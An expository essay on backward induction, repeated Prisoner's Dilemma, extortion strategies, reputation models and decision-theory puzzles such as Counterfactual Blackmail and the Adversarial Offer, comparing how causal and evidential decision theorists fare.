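This is a version of the *centipede game*. On his second turn, A gets 9 by stopping and 8 by continuing, so he stops. B can foresee this, so she stops for 10 instead of continuing for 9. A can foresee that too, so he stops immediately. Both get nothing when they could have had 9 each.

But suppose A continues on his first turn. B then has to estimate the chance, p, that he will make the further mistake of continuing on his second. Continuing is worth 9 + 10p to her and stopping is worth 10, so she should continue if p is above one tenth. A is right to stop at the start only if he expects B's estimate to be low enough to make her stop. Sugden objects that this expectation is an assumption about how irrational people behave, which nothing in the definition of rationality supports. He concludes that in some games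 theorists aren't entitled to assume common knowledge of rationality, even if both players are rational.

### Can the argument be repaired?

In *Backward-Induction Arguments* (1993), the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel replied that the critics had read the assumptions as describing only what the players actually do and believe. He proposed reading the assumptions as also covering what the players would do and believe in situations that never arise. On this reading, the partner would still expect rational play after a surprising move, so cooperating in round 1 couldn't change his expectations. The paradox returns for ideal players, but Sobel stressed that it has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect ones.

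Later versions of this reply specify more exactly what the induction needs. Winter (1994), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction*, describes a minimal condition for games in which players move one at a time. Each player has to know that the players will be rational at later points in the game, but not that they were rational at earlier ones. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) makes a related assumption that players expect rational behaviour in the rest of the game even after irrational moves. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) weakens the assumption further, requiring only that players don't believe they will be irrational in later rounds.

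These conditions are consistent, and they make sense if surprising moves are isolated slips, since a player who presses the wrong button once may well play perfectly afterwards. But eight cooperative moves in a row are harder to dismiss as eight separate slips, and a partner could reasonably take them as evidence about round 9. The repair therefore adds a rule for interpreting surprises, which a rational player could reject.

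Robert Aumann defended backward induction differently. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), he proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. His model, also set out in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022), starts from a set of possible states of the world. Each player knows their own strategy but may be unable to tell some states apart, and knows only what is true in all the states they can't rule out.

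The theorem doesn't directly cover the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, since the players move simultaneously in each round. It also depends on a strong notion of rationality. Aumann (1998) explains in *On the Centipede Game* that the theorem requires common knowledge that each player would choose rationally at every possible turn, including turns that the player knows the game will never reach. Critics had objected to this kind of assumption.

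Aumann then showed that the first player in the centipede game stops immediately even if the players have only common knowledge, at the start, that both will choose rationally on the turns they actually get. In Sugden's version, suppose the game could still reach A's second turn. A would stop there, and B would have known this when she continued, so she would have knowingly taken 9 instead of 10. The game therefore can't get past B's turn. If it reached B's turn, A would have continued knowing that she would stop, and so would have taken −1 instead of 0. So A stops immediately. The proof needs no assumption about what B would think after an irrational move, because it considers only moves that rational players could make.

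Similar reasoning shows that players with common knowledge of rationality will defect in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length. If that knowledge allowed anyone to cooperate, there would be a last round in which it did. A player who cooperated in that round would know that both players would defect in every later round. She could gain 1 by defecting instead, and could still get at least 1 in each later round however her partner reacted. Her cooperation would therefore be irrational, which contradicts the assumption that common knowledge of rationality allowed it.

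This answers the charge that the conclusion depends on a confused story about surprising moves. If the players start with common knowledge that both will choose rationally throughout, they never cooperate. But the proof doesn't show that two rational players will have this knowledge, so Sugden's objection still applies. A rational player could believe that opening with cooperation has a 30% chance of persuading her partner, without being mistaken about her own interests. Aumann also uses "knowledge" to mean absolute certainty, which is stronger than assigning a probability of 1. Binmore maintained that rational players wouldn't necessarily follow backward induction after a surprising move, and later argued in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011) that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted.

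### What comes from CDT and what comes from the beliefs

CDT by itself implies defection only in round 10, where a CDT agent defects whatever she believes about her partner. If an agent following evidential decision theory thinks there is more than a 3/4 chance that her partner will make the same move as she does, cooperating in that round has the higher expected value for her, so she cooperates and the induction can't start.

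In earlier rounds, what CDT recommends depends on what the agent thinks her move will cause. In round 9, let x be the chance that her partner will cooperate in round 10 if she cooperates now, and y the chance that he will if she defects now. Cooperating lowers her payoff in round 9 by 1. She will defect in round 10 either way, and gets 2 more there if he cooperates than if he defects, so cooperating now raises her expected payoff in round 10 by 2(x − y). CDT therefore recommends cooperating if x is greater than y by more than one half. Common knowledge of rationality makes both chances zero, so cooperating would only lower her payoff, and CDT recommends defecting.

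CDT alone therefore accounts for just 1 of the 10 points each player loses. Two CDT agents with suitable beliefs could cooperate for nine rounds and get 19 points each. They lose the other 9 points only if they are sure enough that their partner will defect whatever they do.

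## How can an opponent exploit a causal decision theorist over a known number of rounds?

If an opponent fixes a policy for all ten rounds and lets a CDT agent know what it is, he changes what her moves will cause. Depending on the policy, she may finish ahead of him or far behind.

She beats *tit for tat*, the strategy of cooperating in round 1 and then repeating whatever the other player did in the previous round. Suppose she is certain that her partner will play it throughout. If she defects before the last round, she gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in the next round, because he then defects instead of cooperating. She can defect in round 10 without this loss because no round follows. So she cooperates for nine rounds, defects in the tenth and wins by 21 to 18.

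### A policy that wins by 23 to 11

A more demanding opponent can reverse this. Suppose he takes the role of leader, as Bully does in Chicken, and commits to defect in rounds 1 to 5 and cooperate in rounds 6 to 10, but to defect in every remaining round if she defects before round 10.

If she complies, she cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. She gets nothing in the first five rounds, 2 in each of the next four and 3 in the last, totaling 11. He gets 15 from the first five rounds, 8 from the next four and nothing from the last, totaling 23. If she defects from the start, they both defect throughout and she gets 10, so a CDT agent who knows the policy complies.

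She also has no reason to change her mind partway through. For each round, the table compares what she can still earn if she has complied so far.

| Round | If she keeps complying | If she defects from now on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 |
| 4 | 11 | 7 |
| 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 6 | 11 | 7 |
| 7 | 9 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 |

In round 10 she defects for 3 instead of cooperating for 2, which the policy allows.

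The order of the rounds matters because if the leader cooperated in the first five and defected in the last five, the causal decision theorist would have nothing to gain by cooperating after round 5 and would stop. The leader also can't demand a sixth round, because complying would give her only 9.

The CDT agent gets one point more here than she would under constant defection, which is the outcome when two CDT agents are sure of each other's defection. The leader gets 13 points more, so he takes nearly all of the gain. Any agent who maximises her own payoff against a policy she takes as fixed would comply too, so this weakness isn't unique to CDT.

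She will comply only if she is very confident that he will keep his side of the bargain. Suppose she thinks he might instead always defect. If he does, she would find out in round 6, after six rounds with no payoff, and could then get only 4 from the remaining rounds. If q is her probability that the policy is real, complying is worth 11q + 4(1 − q), which is more than 10 only if q is above 6/7. She would need less confidence if he demanded fewer rounds.

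| Rounds in which he defects | He gets | She gets | Confidence she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 | 18% |
| 2 | 20 | 17 | 30% |
| 3 | 21 | 15 | 44% |
| 4 | 22 | 13 | 63% |
| 5 | 23 | 11 | 86% |

### Why the leader has to bind himself

The leader's threat is easy to believe. Once she has defected and expects him to defect for the rest of the game, she will defect too, so defecting is his best response. His promise to cooperate in round 10 is harder to believe, because she will defect in that round. He would then get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and there is no later round for his choice to affect.

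A CDT leader who can't bind himself would therefore defect in round 10. If she foresees this, the best she can do by playing along is to defect in round 9. That brings her total to 10, which is no more than she would get by refusing at the start. But he can also see that cooperating in round 9 won't change what she does in round 10, so he defects in round 9 as well. Her best total from playing along is then 9, so she refuses in round 1. The backward induction argument that rules out cooperation between two CDT agents also rules out this form of exploitation.

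So a leader who wants 23 points needs a way to commit to an act that will hurt him. Unlike a driver who has committed to going straight in Chicken, he would gain by breaking his commitment at the end, and the follower must be able to see that he can't break it. He might hand the game over to a program that she can read and he can't alter.

### Extortion in long games

In games with no known last round, one player can extort the other without making a final move that lowers their own score. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) discovered a family of strategies, which they called *zero-determinant strategies*, that fix a relationship between the two players' average scores whatever the other player does.

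Their main example uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. The extorter looks only at the previous round. He cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only he did and 7/26 if only his partner did. If both defected, he defects. Over a long game, these probabilities ensure that

his average − 1 = 3 × (her average − 1)

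so he gains three times as much as she does over the 1 point per round that mutual defection would give them.

His partner's best response is to cooperate every time. He then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average, because he moves from cooperating to defecting with probability 2/13 and back with probability 7/26. She averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, per round. He averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73, which is more than the 3 he would get from mutual cooperation. If she always defects, they soon reach mutual defection and stay there, each getting 1 per round.

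Zero-determinant strategies get their name from the proof. If both players base their moves on the previous round, the frequencies of the four possible outcomes settle over time. Press and Dyson found that any weighted sum of the two average scores and a constant is proportional to a determinant, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. The extorter alone controls one column of the grid, and the payoffs determine another. A determinant is zero when one column is a multiple of another, so he can choose his four probabilities to make the determinant, and therefore the weighted sum, zero. His partner can't escape by remembering more of the game, because for any longer-memory strategy there is a short-memory one that earns the same score.

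As with the ten-round policy, the extorter has to leave his partner something. He could demand a ratio higher than three, but as it rises, her best average falls towards 1 and she has less reason to cooperate. His own best average never goes above 13/3, about 4.33. Extorters also do badly against each other. If each demands three times the other's gain, both demands can hold only if neither gains anything, so both average 1. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that such strategies don't last in an evolving population, despite their advantage over individual opponents.

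### When refusing makes sense

Whether the victim should give in depends on whether she can influence the extorter. Press and Dyson contrast a player who only adjusts her strategy to raise her own score with one who has a "theory of mind" and thinks her opponent might change strategy in response to her. In their simulations of the simpler kind of player, the extorter demanded a ratio of five. In every run, her small improvements led her to cooperate fully, and she scored an average of 1.59 to his 3.94.

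A player with a theory of mind can refuse to cooperate in the hope that the extorter will ask for less, though refusing lowers both players' scores. Press and Dyson compare this to the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. But they say that refusing is futile if the extorter has fixed his strategy and won't revise it.

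Causal decision theory can recommend either giving in to extortion or refusing. A causal decision theorist gives in if the extorter won't react, because refusing would only lower her score. Refusing may be worthwhile if he is watching and may back down.

If she refuses the leader's demand in the ten-round game and he doesn't give way, she gets 10, only 1 less than she gets by complying. But suppose there is some chance that, after she defects in round 1, he drops his demand and cooperates from round 2 to round 10. She would then get 1 in round 1, 16 from the next eight rounds and 3 in the last, for a total of 20. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if the chance of his giving way is above one tenth. The leader needs to convince her both that he will keep his promise in round 10 and that he won't reconsider in round 2.

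### How doubt restores cooperation

When a causal decision theorist doesn't know what kind of opponent she faces, a small chance that he will reciprocate can be enough to make her cooperate. Suppose she thinks he plays tit for tat with probability δ and otherwise always defects. She could cooperate through round 9 and defect in round 10, switching to defection earlier if he defects. That gets her 21 against tit for tat and 9 against a constant defector, while defecting throughout gets her 12 against tit for tat and 10 against a constant defector. Cooperating first is better if δ is above one tenth. With the same payoffs and N rounds, the threshold is 1/N, so in a hundred-round game a chance of just over 1% is enough.

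This calculation assumes that a partner who doesn't play tit for tat always defects. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a self-interested partner has a reason to cooperate in some rounds. In the paper's model, one player is rational, but his partner assigns a small probability δ to his being able to play only tit for tat, which had recently won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma tournament.

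If the rational player ever departs from tit for tat, he reveals that he is rational. Backward induction then applies to the rest of the game, and both players defect until it ends. With the payoffs used here, departing earns him at most 2 more than mutual defection would, and he gains nothing afterwards.

Keeping up the pretence can bring him much more. With n rounds left, his partner can cooperate until he first defects and then defect for good. Compared with mutual defection, this gains her n if he really is a tit-for-tat player and loses her at most 1 if he isn't. Her expected gain in equilibrium is therefore at least δn − 1, which grows with the number of rounds left. If he copies tit for tat, his total stays within 3 points of hers, so his expected gain grows too. With enough rounds left, it exceeds anything he could get by defecting, so he cooperates as long as she does.

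Kreps and colleagues derived a limit on how many rounds of defection this leaves. They considered equilibria in which each player's strategy is optimal from every point in the game, given beliefs that the players update as they play. They excluded any equilibrium if another was better for one player and at least as good for the other. With the payoffs used here, nobody defects in the remaining equilibria while more than 8/δ + 3 rounds are left. If δ is 10%, that is 83 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds both players cooperate for at least the first 917.

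The limit implies nothing about a ten-round game, but it is also very loose. In an example from Kreps and colleagues with slightly different payoffs, one player is certain to play tit for tat. Their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although the other player should defect only in the last one.

Cooperation can survive even if the player is rational and his partner knows it, as long as he isn't sure that she knows. He still copies tit for tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she acts as if she were deceived because she benefits too. The same thing happens if he knows that she knows, but she isn't sure that he does. Kreps and colleagues extend this to any number of layers of such doubt, so cooperation collapses only if his rationality is common knowledge.

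Only some kinds of doubt make cooperation possible. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate until near the end, but they may instead end up in one where they don't. If only one player's payoffs are in doubt, both defect in every round.

These are equilibrium results, but the players reason as CDT agents do and take into account how each move will affect the other player's beliefs.

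### The chain store and the value of seeming tough

A player can also use a reputation to intimidate others. In Selten's chainstore paradox, the store gets 5 in each of its 20 markets if the competitor there stays out, 2 if it tolerates the competitor and 0 if it fights. By backward induction, it tolerates all 20 competitors and ends up with 40. If it could deter the first 17 by threatening to fight them, and then tolerated the last three, it would get 91. Even if ten of the 17 entered and it had to fight them, it would get 41. Selten expected well-informed players to disregard the game-theoretic recommendation.

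Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed dropping the search for an equilibrium. He argued that a player in a game of perfect information should assign probabilities to every later choice, including other people's, and then work backwards to the best decision. A causal decision theorist would reason in much the same way. If the chain store thinks that fighting the first competitor would make the others less likely to enter, it may be right to fight.

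In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) explained where such probabilities could come from. They supposed that competitors see a small probability that the store is "strong", meaning that it benefits from fighting. A weak store loses money whenever it fights, but if it ever tolerates a competitor, it reveals that it is weak and all later competitors enter.

In the worked example, a competitor gains 1/2 by entering if the store tolerates it and loses 1/2 if the store fights, so it stays out if it thinks a fight is more likely than not. In the last market, only a strong store would fight, so the competitor stays out only if the store is strong with probability above 1/2. With two markets left, a weak store will sometimes fight to protect its reputation, so the competitor stays out if the probability that the store is strong is above 1/4. The threshold halves with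 each additional market, to 1/8 with three left and 1/16 with four.

If competitors start with a probability of 1/10 that the store is tough, they therefore stay out while at least four markets remain, so in a chain of 20 they stay out of the first 17. Even a weak store keeps those markets without having to fight, because competitors think it might be tough.

When each side has a reputation to protect, both may lose. Kreps and Wilson also analysed a store facing a single competitor that can enter repeatedly, where each is unsure of the other's payoffs. Both may keep fighting in the hope that the other gives in first, even if both are almost certain from the start to lose money in the short run. Kreps and Wilson compare this to Chicken.

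### What people do

In experiments, people cooperate often in games of known length, though rarely in the last round. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses five earlier experiments with 340 participants and reports a new one with students at New York University. The students played 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly matched partner. The games lasted either four or eight rounds, and the students knew the length in advance. They earned between $12.29 and $34.70, depending on their results.

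In both versions, mutual cooperation paid each player 51 units and mutual defection paid 39. In the "easy" version, a lone defector got 63 and a lone cooperator got 22. In the "difficult" version, they got 87 and 5, which made defecting more tempting and cooperating riskier.

The researchers also calculated how confident a player would need to be that a partner would cooperate. The calculation compares always defecting with cooperating until someone defects, and assumes that the partner does one or the other. The table shows this figure and the students' cooperation rates from the sixteenth game on.

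| Version | Confidence needed | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% | 55% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% | 21% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% | 33% |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% | 9% |

Embrey and colleagues tested the common explanation that people cooperate in longer games because they can't reason back through so many rounds. They chose payoffs so that students needed the same confidence in their partner to justify cooperating in the easy four-round game and the difficult eight-round game. If the number of steps mattered in itself, students should have cooperated more in the longer game, but first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two. The students seem to have responded to the risk of cooperating with an unreliable partner, which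 a CDT agent would also consider.

With experience, most students settled on cooperating up to a certain round and defecting from then on, or earlier if their partner defected. It pays to defect one round before one's partner does, so cooperation should unravel from the end, and it slowly did. In the easy eight-round game, among pairs who got past the first round, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved one round earlier for every ten games. When the researchers simulated the students' learning over 1,000 games, some cooperation in the early rounds remained in this version, but it soon fell below 10% in the other three.

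The results of earlier experiments had seemed to conflict on whether experience makes people defect sooner. In a ten-round experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller, first-round cooperation rose from 36% in the first game to 86% in the last, while last-round cooperation fell from 14% to zero. Embrey and colleagues explain that beginners often switch between cooperating and defecting. As they learn to cooperate steadily at the start, their first defection comes later on average, which can hide the unravelling at the end.

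Andreoni and Miller designed the experiment in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* to test the 1982 reputation model, and found that it predicted behaviour well. Embrey and colleagues are more cautious about the model. They found that some people were more willing to cooperate than others, but removing the most cooperative participants from their simulations had only a limited effect on how fast cooperation unravelled. Their students' beliefs also seemed to change a lot from one game to the next, which the 1982 model doesn't cover.

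In a later experiment, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024, *Beliefs in Repeated Games*) asked participants what they expected their partners to do. They found that these expectations were generally accurate and that people's strategies made sense given what they expected. In games of known length, the main error was overestimating how much partners would cooperate towards the end, which the researchers call "late optimism".

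A CDT agent with accurate beliefs about the New York students would sometimes have cooperated. By the last of the easy eight-round games, the most profitable strategy was to cooperate at first and plan to defect from round 5 or 6. In the difficult eight-round game, defecting from the start was most profitable.

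## Can a causal decision theorist be led to hand over money?

So far, the causal decision theorist has lost by taking the best option her opponent left her, not by giving up money she could have kept. A blackmailer can come close to making her give up such money, and a seller who predicts her choices even slightly better than chance can make her do it.

### A threat made only to those who will pay

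In *Counterfactual Blackmail*, a problem from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, an AI program has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher known for his honesty gets hold of its source code, which lets him predict perfectly what it will do. He has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the program at least $150 million each. The virus stays dormant for a day after its release and never activates if the program sends him $100 million in that time. He is very cautious and will release the virus only if he is quite sure the program will pay.

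Suppose the researcher has released the virus. Paying costs the program $100 million and refusing costs it at least $150 million. Nothing the program does now can undo the release, so CDT recommends paying. The researcher can work this out from the code, so he releases the virus and collects the money. If he saw from the code that the program would refuse, he would leave it alone, because releasing the virus would lose him $150 million and gain him nothing.

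| What the program would do | What the researcher does | Program's result | Researcher's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Releases the virus | −$100 million | +$100 million |
| Refuse | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The program that would refuse to pay does better for the same reason as a driver in Chicken whose policy is to go straight no matter what. An agent that follows updateless decision theory refuses to pay.

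Refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose he reads a program correctly with probability *a*, and releases the virus whenever he expects payment. If the virus does exactly $150 million of damage, a program that pays loses 100*a* million dollars on average and one that refuses loses 150(1 − *a*) million. Refusing is cheaper if *a* is above 60%. At 90%, refusing costs $15 million on average and paying costs $90 million. But refusing helps only against a blackmailer who predicts his victims' responses before choosing them. If he releases the virus regardless, a refuser loses $150 million and a payer loses $100 million.

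CDT does well in *Evidential Blackmail*, a similar case from the same paper. The program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, then writes to the program asking for $100 million in just two cases: if there is no scandal and he predicts that it will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't. His letter explains all this. An EDT program that gets the letter pays, because it treats paying as evidence that there is no scandal, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. A CDT program refuses, because paying can't affect whether there is a scandal. On average, the EDT program loses $100.2 million and the CDT program loses $0.6 million.

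In Counterfactual Blackmail, both of the program's options cost it money by the time it has a choice. The case is therefore not an example of the most damaging kind of exploitation, in which an agent accepts a loss it was free to refuse. Oesterheld and Conitzer devised an offer that the agent can turn down at no cost.

### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted her choice and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy, so both boxes contain money if he expected her to buy neither. Both believe his prediction has a 75% chance of being right. She cares only about how much money she makes on average, and has no coin or other random device whose result he can't foresee.

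Whichever box she buys is empty if the seller predicted her choice correctly and contains $3 if he didn't. The box is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average and she pays $1 for it, so she loses an average of $0.25 to the seller. EDT values each purchase at −$0.25, so it recommends buying nothing.

CDT uses the probabilities she had before deciding, because her choice can't change what is in the boxes. Let p₁ be her probability that he predicted she would buy B1, p₂ that he predicted B2, and p₀ that he predicted she would buy nothing. The three add up to 1. B1 contains money unless he predicted that she would buy it, so the chance that it does is p₀ + p₂. For B2, the chance is p₀ + p₁. Together, these come to

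(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

which is at least 1. At least one of the boxes must therefore have a chance of 1/2 or more of containing money. Buying that box has an expected value of at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and buying nothing is worth 0. So CDT recommends buying a box, whatever she believes about the prediction.

Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that he predicted B1, a 30% chance that he predicted B2 and a 20% chance that he predicted neither. She then gives B1 a 50% chance of containing money and B2 a 70% chance. Buying B1 is worth $0.50 to her and buying B2 is worth $1.10, so she buys B2. Her purchase is strong evidence that he predicted it, so she now thinks there is only a 25% chance that the box contains anything. She would gladly sell the box back for $0.80. She could have foreseen this change of mind, but the calculation that led her to buy doesn't include it.

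### Paying to avoid the offer

The buyer loses only on average, and CDT and EDT disagree about how to calculate that average. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore added an earlier choice that makes the loss certain. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, he offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. He hasn't tried to predict whether she would accept, and she can't bind herself on Monday to a particular choice on Tuesday.

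On Monday, the causal decision theorist treats her choice on Tuesday like any other future event. She knows she will buy a box, though perhaps not which one, and that it will probably be empty. She expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday, so she pays $0.20 to avoid it. She is then $0.20 poorer whatever the seller predicted, although she could have turned down both offers and lost nothing. This is a *Dutch book*, a set of deals that an agent accepts even though they guarantee a loss.

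Paying on Monday is sensible for anyone who expects to follow CDT on Tuesday. An agent who followed EDT on Monday but knew she would switch to CDT the next day would also pay. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the Dutch book is possible because of the prospect of buying a box on Tuesday.

### How well does the seller need to predict?

A causal decision theorist might reply that nobody could predict her well enough. With $3 in the boxes, the seller needs to be right more than two thirds of the time to make a profit. But if he puts in less money, he can make a profit with a much smaller advantage over chance.

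Since the buyer is certain to buy a box, the seller could predict her choice correctly half the time by guessing. Suppose he is right with probability 1/2 + ε and puts in X dollars instead of $3. She expects to gain at least X/2 − 1 dollars from buying at least one of the boxes, so she buys if X is above 2. He collects $1 and pays out (1/2 − ε)X on average, so he makes a profit if X is below 2/(1 − 2ε). For any ε above zero, some values of X meet both conditions.

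| Seller's accuracy | Money he puts in | Least that CDT expects to gain from the better box | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2.02 | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| 55% | $2.10 | 5 cents | 5.5 cents |
| 60% | $2.25 | 12.5 cents | 10 cents |
| 75% | $3.00 | 50 cents | 25 cents |

Without a random device, the buyer is safe only if she is completely unpredictable. People generally aren't, even when being predictable costs them money. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a computer program that makes no random choices, a seller with its code can predict it perfectly. If being predictable in this way meant that the program didn't really follow CDT, then whether it follows CDT would depend on who has read its code.

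### Tossing a coin

Suppose the buyer chooses between the boxes by flipping a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict. At least one box contains $3, so she has at least an even chance of getting it and gains at least $0.50 on average.

CDT never requires her to toss the coin. The value of tossing is the average of the two boxes' values, so it can't be higher than the value of the better box. CDT allows the toss only if she thinks the boxes are equally good, and in that case she could just as well choose alphabetically, which would make her predictable again if she always did it.

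In Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014), Death has predicted whether a traveller will be in Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow and will be waiting there. For a small fee, a merchant will decide where she goes by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. Yucheng Lu's *On Dicing with Death* sets the value of survival at 10 and the fee at Δ. The values of going to Aleppo and staying in Damascus add up to 10, so one of them is worth at least 5. The coin is worth 5 − Δ, so CDT never recommends paying for it, however small the fee, even though it would raise her chance of survival from almost nothing to one half. Lu defends CDT by arguing that the story needs to explain how Death can foresee everything except the coin, and that the case for tossing it looks weaker once there is an explanation.

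In a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the outcome depends on whether Death can predict what an undecided traveller will do. If she can't settle on either city, something other than deliberation has to break the tie, and this will seem random to her. With a fee of *d*, Schwarz's four cases come out as follows.

| What Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
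|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | Stay undecided, average 5 | Toss the coin, average 5 − *d* |
| Only the coin | Stay undecided, average 5 | Any choice, average 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | No stable choice | Toss the coin, average 5 − *d* |
| Both | No stable choice | Any choice, average 0 |

An undecided agent can therefore do better than one who follows EDT, but only if the predictor can't foresee how her indecision will end.

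The seller in the Adversarial Offer can also discourage coin tosses. Leaving both boxes empty when he predicts a toss may not work, because a buyer who suspects this might conclude that the boxes are empty and keep her dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he instead watch her and empty the boxes if he sees her toss a coin. Tossing a coin would cause her to lose her dollar, so CDT tells her not to. She is left with the original choice and buys a box. They see no reason to think noticing a coin toss is less realistic than predicting a choice.

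A buyer who thinks she might be a simulation can also be exploited. Cooper and colleagues consider a seller who predicts her choice by simulating her and always puts $3 in exactly one box. If the simulation buys a box, he puts the money in the other one, and if it buys nothing, he picks a box at random. The best policy is to choose between the boxes at random, and CDT supports this if the buyer and the simulation can randomise independently. If they can't, CDT still favours buying a box. Whatever she expects the simulation to do, the real buyer does better by buying the box it is less likely to buy than by buying nothing. So as long as she thinks she might be the real buyer, she prefers to buy.

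### Choices that remain best once made

Many causal decision theorists would say that CDT doesn't recommend buying either box. They require a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that CDT still ranks it best given what the agent believes after deciding on it. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable because it is the dominant act.

Buying B1 is not ratifiable. Once she has decided to buy it, she thinks there is at least a 75% chance that the money is in B2, so she would rather buy B2. The same applies to buying B2. Buying nothing isn't ratifiable either. If she decides on that, she thinks there is a 75% chance that he foresaw it and filled both boxes, so buying either one is worth at least $1.25.

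Schwarz concludes in *More troublesome sequential choices* that the causal decision theorist should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, staying undecided is as good as tossing a free coin. She then makes a profit on average, has no reason to pay on Monday, and does better than an EDT agent who buys nothing.

If the seller can foresee it, neither indecision nor any choice is stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is still intuitively better than buying a box, but he would understand someone who said that rationality neither permits nor forbids anything here. A buyer who expected to make the mistake of buying a box would then be right to pay $0.20 on Monday. Schwarz isn't sure how bad that payment would be, since he doesn't think CDT approves of the purchase that makes it necessary.

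This defence therefore works only if the seller cannot predict what an undecided buyer will do. *When to take one box, when to take two* considers a related problem in which an agent also bets on whether Newcomb's predictor was right. It concludes that such a problem might be possible to set up only if CDT followers who seem to be randomising in their heads are actually predictable.

Schwarz also objects to the name "orthodox CDT" for a theory that uses the agent's beliefs from before she started deliberating. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, he suggests calling it "strawman CDT" instead, since he knows of nobody who has defended it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow replied in the comments that he has heard people defend it in conversation. Gallow himself uses "orthodox CDT" for the view that an act is permissible at a time if it has the highest expected value at that time, which Brad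 Armendt has defended in print. Schwarz accepted this description, as long as the relevant time is the time of choice.

Requiring ratifiability can leave an agent with no acceptable option even when some options are clearly better than others. In one of Schwarz's examples, Death foresees direct choices 60% of the time but always foresees how indecision ends. The traveller therefore has a 40% chance of survival if she chooses a city outright and none if she stays undecided. Schwarz finds it tempting to say that she should pick a city, even though neither choice is ratifiable.

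One way to allow this is to add a rule for cases where no option is stable. *Dicing with death* suggests comparing the options by how well the agent would expect to do if she had decided on each. In the Adversarial Offer, that gives −$0.25 for each box and $0 for buying nothing, so she would keep her dollar. But EDT uses these same figures, so a causal decision theorist who adopted this rule would be using EDT's method whenever her own gave no stable answer.

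Theories that avoid instability altogether also have a drawback. Gallow argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that no plausible stable theory satisfies Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Roughly, the principle is that if an agent would prefer one act to another whether or not some event occurs, she should also prefer it when she doesn't know whether the event occurs. The usual argument for two-boxing relies on a causal version of this principle.

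Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different change to CDT, one that keeps two-boxing. The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities instead of one, and judge each act by the set under which it does worst. Under one set B1 is probably empty, and under another B2 is, so both purchases look bad and she buys nothing. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, since that is better by $1,000 under every set. The change requires her to give up the principle that she should always be willing to accept at least one of two opposite bets, which some people consider part of rationality. The two boxes are roughly such a pair, because one pays out if the other doesn't.

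### A loss that ratifiability doesn't prevent

Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* presents a case, *Utility Cycle*, in which a causal decision theorist pays money and gets nothing in return, even though her choice is ratifiable. There are three boxes, A, B and C, and the agent will get one of them. A predictor who is right 80% of the time has forecast which one she will get. The predicted box is empty, the next one in the cycle contains $100, and the one after that contains a bill for $100. For example, if the prediction was A, B contains the $100 and C contains the bill.

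She tells an assistant to fetch A. He offers to bring B instead for $60, and says that C is no longer available. If she keeps A, the predictor probably foresaw that, so B probably contains $100. If she switches to B, the predictor probably foresaw that, so A probably contains the bill. In both cases B is worth $70 more than A on average, so CDT recommends paying the $60, and she will still think the choice was right after making it.

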